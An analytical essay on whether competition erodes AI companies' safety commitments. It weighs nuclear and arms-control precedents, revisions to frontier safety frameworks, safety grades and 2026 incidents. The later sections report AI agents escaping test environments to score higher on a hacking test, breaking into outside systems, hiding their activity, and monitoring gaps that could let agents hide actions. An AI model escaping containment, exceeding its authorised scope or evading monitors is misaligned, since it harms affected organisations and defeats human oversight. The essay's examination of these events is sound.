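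Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in this kind of research and found that deregulation had a much smaller effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns, which was not statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The two sides disagree about whether safety improved, but neither found that competition made it worse. A study of deregulated airlines, railways and British nuclear power, described by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, also found no widespread lapses, but it warned that rapid changes in management and staffing could create hazards. This warning is relevant to AI companies because they change quickly.

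So financial pressure can improve safety when an unsafe plant soon stops earning money, but Hausman stresses that this requires a regulator that can shut the plant down. She also warns that an owner who expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs. An AI developer's incentives are often the opposite of a reactor owner's, because a model with a hidden dangerous ability keeps earning money while it is on sale, and the developer loses money by stopping to investigate.

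An organisation can also keep these pressures away from the people who decide what is safe. After the submarine USS *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the US Navy took 54 days to set up a new safety system. Managers responsible for cost and schedule could choose only from designs that a separate technical authority had approved. The oil spill commission reports that the Navy had lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat before this system, and had since lost none certified under it. The Navy had no competitor trying to launch first, but an AI company could adopt the same division of powers without its rivals' agreement.

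### After the Cuban missile crisis

The arms-control precedents that Amodei cites are a harder test of what fear can achieve, because states have no regulator above them. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two countries were closer to nuclear war than they had ever been.

Some agreements followed within a year. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, because urgent messages had taken hours to arrive during the crisis. In August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. These steps required little sacrifice and did not limit anyone's arsenal. Each side could also detect most forbidden tests from outside the other's territory, partly by collecting radioactive dust from the air.

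Underground nuclear tests were hard to tell apart from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. The Soviets offered two or three, and the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground testing legal. Both countries conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

The first limits on long-range missiles came only in 1972. The Soviet Union had been far behind the United States in 1962, and many of its leaders concluded from their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis that they needed a bigger arsenal. The crisis therefore encouraged both a test ban and a build-up. By 1972 the Soviets had caught up in the number of missiles, so they could accept a freeze near existing levels.

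Verification advanced slowly too. The 1972 agreements relied largely on satellites, which could count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile. The agreements did not limit warheads, and both sides added them. The two countries did not regularly inspect missile sites on each other's territory until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, 25 years after the crisis. Under that treaty, each country also stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants.

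If AI follows this pattern, a scare will quickly produce measures that require little sacrifice, such as the exchange of testing methods that Bessent favours, but limits that require more will take much longer. If AI agents become as dangerous within a year as Amodei fears, governments will have to move far faster than they did after the Cuban missile crisis.

### Which conditions AI companies meet

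AI companies share the blame for one another's accidents only in part. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the oil spill commission as writing that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its viability, depends on its "lowest-performing members". An AI catastrophe would probably bring harsh rules for every developer. But a smaller accident at one company could help its competitors, because a business that loses faith in ChatGPT can switch to Claude. Most utilities in 1979 had little to gain from another's trouble, because they sold power at regulated prices in their own territories.

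Frontier AI developers clearly meet the condition of being few. There are fewer of them than there were nuclear utilities, and far fewer than the 180 or so members of the chemical association. They could easily meet in private, as the utilities did through INPO, but some would refuse to take part. France and China stayed out of the test ban, and China exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere in 1964. The ban survived because two extra testers did not threaten the superpowers' position, but a single AI developer close to the frontier could undo the others' restraint.

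AI companies fall furthest short on visible performance. Nuclear operators track emergency shutdowns and radiation doses, and chemical plants have to report emissions whether or not they belong to an industry club. AI developers have no agreed measure of how close they are to losing control of a model. They could inspect each other, as nuclear operators do through INPO, but a team from OpenAI and Google inspecting Anthropic would learn its trade secrets. Embedded evaluators avoid that problem if they keep what they see confidential.

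Even with good records, an industry can focus on the wrong danger. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, Congress passed a new law and Exxon rebuilt its safety system. Tanker safety improved, but the oil spill commission found that companies and regulators did too little to apply the lessons to deepwater drilling, where the next major spill began in 2010. AI developers could likewise secure the closed environments where they test hacking but miss a different kind of failure.

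Sanctions against AI companies are weak. Frontier developers don't need a licence in America, so no agency can withdraw one. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework up to $1 million, a trivial sum beside what Anthropic has committed to spend on chips and servers. The oil spill commission gives an example from banking of what can happen when a regulator relies on companies to cooperate. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Banks such as Bear Stearns misjudged the danger of a fall in house prices, and in 2008 the agency's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

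## Whether AI developers kept their safety commitments under competition

The Securities and Exchange Commission could end a voluntary programme that had failed, but AI developers write their own safety frameworks, judge their own compliance and can revise the rules when they see fit. Between 2023 and June 2026, the three leading developers kept some promises and added safeguards, but each loosened its promise to stop if its safeguards weren't ready. Competition explains most of that loosening, though it explains some of their other changes much less well.

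### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the required safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote in a footnote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called the pause perhaps the most notable part of its own policy.

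The policy had its first serious test in May 2025. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical article from that month, safety evaluators had found that Claude Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic kept its commitment by switching on the stricter safeguards that its policy called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The safeguards were ready at the time, and Anthropic later judged that their cost had been reasonable.

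Anthropic had also narrowed the promise that month. ASL-3 required security against thieves, and the earlier wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to Anthropic's change log, the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have met the earlier standard.

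Anthropic also promised in 2023 to define the next level, ASL-4, before training any model that needed ASL-3. It did part of this in March 2025, when it described some of the more dangerous capabilities that would require stronger safeguards. But in February 2026 it still called the higher levels largely undefined.

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect that month and removed the general promise to pause. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company must delay its work in only two situations, and both concern models powerful enough to squeeze two years of AI progress into one:

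- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

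If several companies are close together and one of them is careless, neither rule applies. A promise to stop would matter most in this situation, which Anthropic thinks is likely. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, but any company can do that.

Anthropic's main reason for changing the rule was that the developers with the weakest protections would "set the pace" if careful ones stopped. It acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it was acting on harm it expected from a pause, not harm it had already suffered. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

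Anthropic also gave reasons that seem unrelated to competition. It said that its test results were unclear, that the American government had little interest in regulation, and that one company might not be able to build some safeguards alone. It noted that the research institute RAND describes security against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible".

But the 2023 policy required Anthropic to pause if a necessary safeguard was impossible. That impossibility became a reason to drop the pause only because Anthropic would not accept falling behind. Government inaction matters for the same reason, because it left the company's rivals free to continue. Unclear tests are a good reason to rewrite the thresholds, but not to remove the consequences of passing them. Competition therefore seems to be the main cause, though the only direct evidence of Anthropic's reasoning comes from Anthropic.

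*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recalls a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such commitments "once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. The prediction was right about the pause, but Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

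A political explanation for Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment is less convincing. The company's dispute with the Department of War came at around the same time, but its scaling policy did not cover the disputed uses, so dropping the commitment would have been an odd concession.

### Thresholds that moved

In October 2024 Anthropic also stopped treating early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for its ASL-3 safeguards. It had come to believe that this ability did not require such strong protection at the level it had chosen. A company without rivals might have made the same correction.

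The change to the threshold for AI research looks more suspicious. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to show in detail how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a much higher one, based on two years of progress in a single year.

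Anthropic did not abandon the underlying concern. It had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, and version 3.0 made sabotage a separate category. But a company that raises a threshold as its models approach it has little reason to expect outsiders to trust the next threshold much.

In place of the old commitments, Anthropic promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead by pointing to the carelessness of others, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to protect the company's mission. By its own account, Anthropic had met two of the roadmap's goals by April, one of which was to start ambitious research projects on security.

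Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to think it was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also say the public lost a signal, because a leading company that stopped work over danger would have got governments' attention in a way that a long risk report will not. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, stresses that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. People who had relied on those commitments could not hold the people who made them to their word.

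### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, let the company release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and keep developing a model only if that risk was "high" or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI published a new version and said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

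Under the conditions OpenAI attached to this clause, it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, tell the public about the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards on the more protective side. The company is not known to have used the clause by June 2026. In July 2025 it applied its safeguards for high biological risk to a product called ChatGPT agent, even though it had no definite proof that they were necessary.

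The argument for the clause is sensible only for some dangers. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's model, the same help from OpenAI's model may add very little danger. The risk of an AI system escaping human control is different, because each new system adds its own chance of an accident, even if a rival has already been careless. If two systems each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent, nearly double the risk from one system.

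Google DeepMind's equivalent is its Frontier Safety Framework. In the first version, in May 2024, the company said that if a model reached a danger threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would pause development or deployment, or take other steps to keep the model below the dangerous level. In February 2025 it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other developers did the same. Google added this condition about two months before OpenAI added its own and a year before Anthropic's version 3.0. Like Anthropic, it reasoned that safeguards at one company protect society little if other companies lack them.

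The same revision widened the range of dangers the framework covered, even as Google promised less about how it would respond to them. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) notes that Google added a section on the risk that AI systems would deliberately undermine human control. Later revisions added manipulation and the use of models inside the company.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the AI policy research centre GovAI, finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their frameworks that they consider how much risk their models add to that of competitors' models. Any of them might therefore lower its safeguards after another releases a model carelessly. These clauses don't prove that a company has cut corners, since they have no effect until a company uses them. But they make it harder for careful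 companies to reassure each other, because each has said in advance that its own care depends on what the others do.

### The claim about nine of twelve companies

One newspaper has reported a much wider retreat. According to a picture caption in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for caution and then changed them as competition increased. The caption doesn't name the nine companies or cite a study, so readers can't tell what was counted.

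The number 12 may come from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which lists 12 companies that have published a safety framework. An earlier edition (METR, 2025) compared nine newer frameworks with the first three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If the caption's nine comes from there, it is the number of companies that published a framework after those three, not the number that moved a threshold. This is only a guess at how the claim arose.

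By the best-supported count, four companies have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and its reviewers used the phrase "moving goalpost". Some of the companies cited their competitors, but the index does not attribute every change to competition.

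### Less time to test

The main evidence that competition shortened safety tests is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving testers days to evaluate its models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing, long after a test of a few days would have ended.

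OpenAI's reply about automated tests explains how it could do more testing in less time, but not why outside experts got so little time. METR, which examined OpenAI's o3 model that same month, wrote that it had done its work in a relatively short time and might have found stronger abilities with more effort. This matters because METR complained publicly under its own name, while the newspaper's sources were anonymous.

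GPT-4 is an imperfect comparison, however. Six months of testing was unusually long even then, and GPT-4 was a large advance whose behavior was hard to predict. Companies now release models every few months, so a six-month test might end after a stronger model was already on sale. Rapid releases are partly a result of competition, but they also mean that each model differs less from the previous one, which testers have already examined.

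Anthropic's first safety policy required new tests at least every three months. In 2024 the company admitted that one round had been three days late and that some tests had left out basic methods of drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval to six months because it thought the shorter one led to rushed work. The delay was trivial and Anthropic reported it voluntarily, but the missing methods could have made a model look safer than it was, and outsiders would have had trouble discovering the omission.

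The evidence supports the claim that OpenAI shortened some important tests in 2025, but it does not show that testing got worse across the industry. No developer publishes a consistent record of how many hours its testers spend on each model. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. They still wanted the company to examine the risks of using a new model internally before staff used it widely, instead of afterwards.

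### Independent grades

For the index, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators, such as outside testing and protection for whistleblowers. Seven experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
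|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |

Of the other four, China's Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, while DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. OpenAI's grade had fallen from a C+ six months earlier, while Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's had not changed.

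Competition alone can't account for such large differences. Anthropic and xAI compete for many of the same customers, researchers and chips, yet Anthropic scored four times as high. Leaders' beliefs evidently make a difference. The low marks in the last column are harder to blame on one company's culture, because no company did better than a D+ at preparing for AI that could escape human control. Nobody has a complete solution in this area, and it is where a company can gain least by acting alone.

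The grades measure what companies disclose as well as what they do. The institute had to take official reports as truthful and could not examine how well a company protects its models from theft. The panel is also not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of its members are prominent advocates of action against catastrophic risk. Mistral objects that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt, even though their customers can build in their own controls. That may explain part of Mistral's score, but not why it had no published safety framework.

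Another group reached a similarly low opinion by a different method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the results ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Six months before the latest grades, though, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited Meta and xAI with meaningful steps towards structured frameworks. Lagging companies were writing new rules while leading ones were loosening theirs, as one would expect if companies copy the kind of framework that most of their rivals would accept.

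The 2026 reviewers also recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had retreated from bans on military work. Government demand and politics probably explain this better than competition between the companies. In February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, it described a global contest for AI leadership and argued that democracies should win it. Yet Anthropic lost a contract because of its dispute with the Department of War, although rivals were willing to take such work.

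### Cooperation between rivals

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the other's tests. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, such as planning an attack, while OpenAI's o3 generally behaved as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that Claude often declined to answer factual questions when it was unsure, up to 70 percent of the time in one test. OpenAI's own models answered more of the questions but made more mistakes.

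Both companies therefore let a direct competitor publish unflattering facts about their products, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition rules out cooperation on safety. Their relations were not otherwise friendly. Anthropic had just cut off OpenAI's ordinary commercial access to Claude, but made an exception for safety testing.

The companies also gave up little in the exercise. They tested models that were already on sale, so neither had to delay a release, and neither gave the other the right to stop one. Testing an unreleased model would have been far more useful to the public, but much riskier for the company that shared it.

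Information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, follows the same pattern. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to tell one another about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. Anthropic had promised in its 2023 policy to take part in similar sharing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it keeps a list of dangerous chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities, which it shares only with selected organisations, including the Forum.

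There are good reasons to keep such a list secret, but secrecy means the public must rely on the members' word for how much they share and whether anyone changes a model as a result. A warning about a new way to trick models protects everyone and gives away little, so companies have reason to share it even in a fierce race. Their willingness to share such warnings is therefore weak evidence that they would delay models together.

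### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a much larger sacrifice in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but released it only to its cyber defence partners. The Future of Life Institute reports that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in virtually every major operating system and web browser. It could write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

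Anthropic's scaling policy did not require this restraint. Williams and Freund had noticed that version 3.0, then less than two months old, no longer mentioned cyber operations. The company held back a valuable product without any written promise to do so, soon after it had dropped its best-known promise to hold back. A safety framework can therefore be a poor guide to a developer's conduct, which may be more or less cautious than the framework requires.

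The danger here was unusually clear. Anthropic could see the flaws, defenders could repair them, and a few months' delay would clearly help. If criminals had used the model to attack hospitals or banks, the victims would have known to blame Anthropic. The company therefore had reason to be cautious for its own sake as well as the public's, and it thought it had a lead of several months that it could use to delay. A restricted release also saved scarce computing power and brought excellent publicity, so conviction may not have been its only motive. Outside software makers can confirm the flaws in their own products, but even Anthropic may not know how long it would have waited with a rival close behind.

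Anthropic ended the wait in June by releasing a successor, Fable 5, to the public. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Anthropic had decided the model was ready, but for the first time in this record, the government did not leave that decision to the developer.

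## What developers did after the incidents of 2026

The government suspended Fable 5 even though its developer wanted to go ahead. A few weeks later, in July, agents running OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which gave developers a strong reason to restrain themselves. The agents had escaped a closed environment to score higher on a test of hacking ability, according to Axios, and they also got into the systems of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company.

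The problem went beyond one break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) lists Hugging Face and four other services among the victims. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* adds that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic had a similar problem when its Claude models left supposedly sealed test environments and entered the real systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

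Sutskever predicted that companies would become much more careful once they could see AI's power. After July the danger was hard for anyone in the industry to miss, so the following months are the best test of his prediction so far. But lawsuits, official inquiries and share sales also put pressure on the companies during those months, so any increase in caution may not have been due to the danger alone.

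### What the companies stopped

| Date in 2026 | Response | Trigger | Cost and length | Did a rival match it? | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused part of its training | Hugging Face attack and signs of dangerous hacking ability in a new model | "Great cost and delays"; two weeks, longer for the largest run | Anthropic also halted some work, separately | No |
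| August | Anthropic halted external hacking tests and paused riskier training environments | Apparently its own models' intrusions | Cost unknown; several weeks for the training environments | OpenAI had its own pause | No |
| 12 September | Amodei called for a slower pace, and Altman and Musk agreed | Faster progress and the Hugging Face attack | Nothing immediate | In words, though Zuckerberg disagreed | There was no specific promise to check |
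| 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators | The same | Staff time and access to secrets; work began in October and November | Yes, but on weaker terms at OpenAI | Partly, through the evaluators' reports |
| 20 September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | No known match | Evaluators had not verified the repairs |
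| 28 September (reported) | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model failed internal safety tests | Lost sales of unknown size; length unknown | No known match | No |
| 29 September | Six companies signed a White House accord | Public alarm and political pressure | Little, since it is voluntary | Yes | Only as far as each company's auditor can |
| Late 2026 | Anthropic put back its next training run | Safety concerns | Six weeks | No known match | Nobody outside saw the original date |

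OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might reach "Critical", the highest danger level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

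Before July, OpenAI did not monitor every training run and test in which models used tools. It now requires this for all its stronger models, and staff are expected to stop the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. OpenAI gives no figure for the "great cost and delays" of its new security standards, but it estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers. A developer with a fixed supply of chips could therefore do about a sixth less of that work. Unlike a pause, this loss continues for as long as the monitoring does, and a less careful rival can avoid it.

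The new standards did not prevent another escape. In September a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after teams of AI agents had tried to break out of the company's closed environments. The agents reached the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had found. The company said none of the routes would have let agents escape easily while hiding from its monitors.

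Outsiders have less reason for confidence. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that they had not verified this.

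The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, as METR found, losing all 25 days would reduce the length of task a company's model can complete by about 13 percent. OpenAI may have lost less time because some training and research continued, or more because many Astra workloads were still waiting for better security after the first two weeks. On the same assumption, Anthropic's six-week delay means a reduction of about 21 percent. These losses are noticeable, but the delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks researchers could use.

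Anthropic described its own halts on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) explains that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI gave up a planned product because of its own tests, which is better evidence of caution than a pause to repair a leaking test environment. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and business customers would eventually have complained about it.

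### What continued

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after it announced the first pause. Five days later, according to Axios, it revealed that a stronger model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. OpenAI was therefore already working with a successor to the model that had alarmed it in August.

Anthropic and Google both announced new models during OpenAI's second pause. Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported a launch on 22 September, two days after the pause began. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before the pause ended, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Neither company necessarily took advantage of the pause, since a launch takes a long time to prepare and OpenAI did not make the pause public until several days after it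 began. Google also restricted access to Argon at first. But if the companies had any arrangement to slow down together, it did not cover releases.

Spending did not stop either. Axios calls the construction of AI infrastructure the most expensive bet of its kind in history and says roughly 40 percent of the stock market depends on AI. Anthropic, for example, would still owe rent on its chips and servers during a pause. With costs like these, a developer could afford to pause for two weeks but would find a year very hard to bear.

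OpenAI's experience still counts against the strongest version of the claim that no developer can slow down alone. It paused twice without a promise from anyone else, and it kept its place at the frontier after the first pause. A company can evidently pause for a few weeks without losing that place, but nobody has tested a delay long enough for a rival to take the lead.

### Whether the evaluators are in place

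Anthropic kept Amodei's pledge in less than five weeks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it had started to give a team from METR employee-like access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, the six researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

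Anthropic also gave up its right to block METR's reports. It can ask METR to remove only certain information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR can publicly say what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. This answers part of the objection that the evaluators would not be independent, because a company that controls publication can suppress unfavorable findings. The change does not settle who will pay for evaluators over the long term.

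METR is the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. The choice of Accenture is harder to defend, because Anthropic writes that evaluators should not own equity in the companies they examine or depend on them financially, yet Tom's Guide points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such ties.

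Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give embedded evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
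- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and plans to test the company's monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning rewards without doing the intended task.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

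These are serious investigations by capable people, but they have less access than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot "much more restrictive". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage an employee who wanted to report a problem quietly.

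Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a project short enough to end before OpenAI finishes training its next major model. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says that Transluce can see only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved, and that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones is not a neutral critic, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI acknowledged the narrower scope in a footnote.

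OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no accepted standard yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The terms also prevent OpenAI from demanding a redaction from Apollo just because a finding is unfavourable, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

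Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, is glad the programme exists but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, though OpenAI has kept part of the promise by letting outsiders in and agreeing to published reports, and it might still keep the rest.

A dispute over firings makes that harder to believe. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a republished CNBC report, says that OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information and disputes their account of its motives. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but either way the remaining staff may now hesitate to speak to evaluators.

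Investigators need time as much as access. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR and Redwood had six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they left a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. A team that stays for months can ask better questions, but it will probably still depend on AI to read most of the records.

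### Coordination between companies and between states

Each pause was one company's decision about its own systems. The promises about evaluators came closer to coordination, because OpenAI publicly promised to match Anthropic. METR now works inside both companies, which should help it compare their practices, but it has not promised either company that the other will slow down.

The White House accord went further by including companies that had made no such promise. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. The accord is voluntary and encourages each company to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator". Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing". The accord concerns auditing and internal controls, so a company could comply fully without slowing its model training.

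A weak common standard can make it easier for a company to abandon a stronger promise of its own. OpenAI presented its November programme as support for its commitments under the accord and, as Mowshowitz notes, did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The programme plausibly satisfies the accord, which six companies signed, and OpenAI may find it convenient if people judge the company by that and forget Altman's pledge.

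By November, when Amodei was still arguing for a limit on the pace of development, apparently none had been agreed. Altman has told reporters that he talked to White House officials about the "need" to pace development and that OpenAI helped shape the wording of the employees' petition. But in Axios, the New York legislator Alex Bores accuses OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits. It is a common complaint that AI companies welcome regulation in general but resist particular bills.

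The United States and China made a modest start by agreeing to talks on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in late September that the two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. Before leaving for Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. Its aims included a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

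The leaders met for an hour on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Bessent as saying they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue.

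The two leaders also want different things. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation at the same gathering, while Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks together. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes fresh friction at the time over American restrictions on advanced AI chips. The Chinese government could see an American proposal to slow down as another attempt to hold China back.

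An incident channel would be useful even between rivals, as the hotline was after the Cuban missile crisis. But Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to tell each other about. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Neither country has accepted a limit on how fast its companies develop AI.

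### Other reasons for caution

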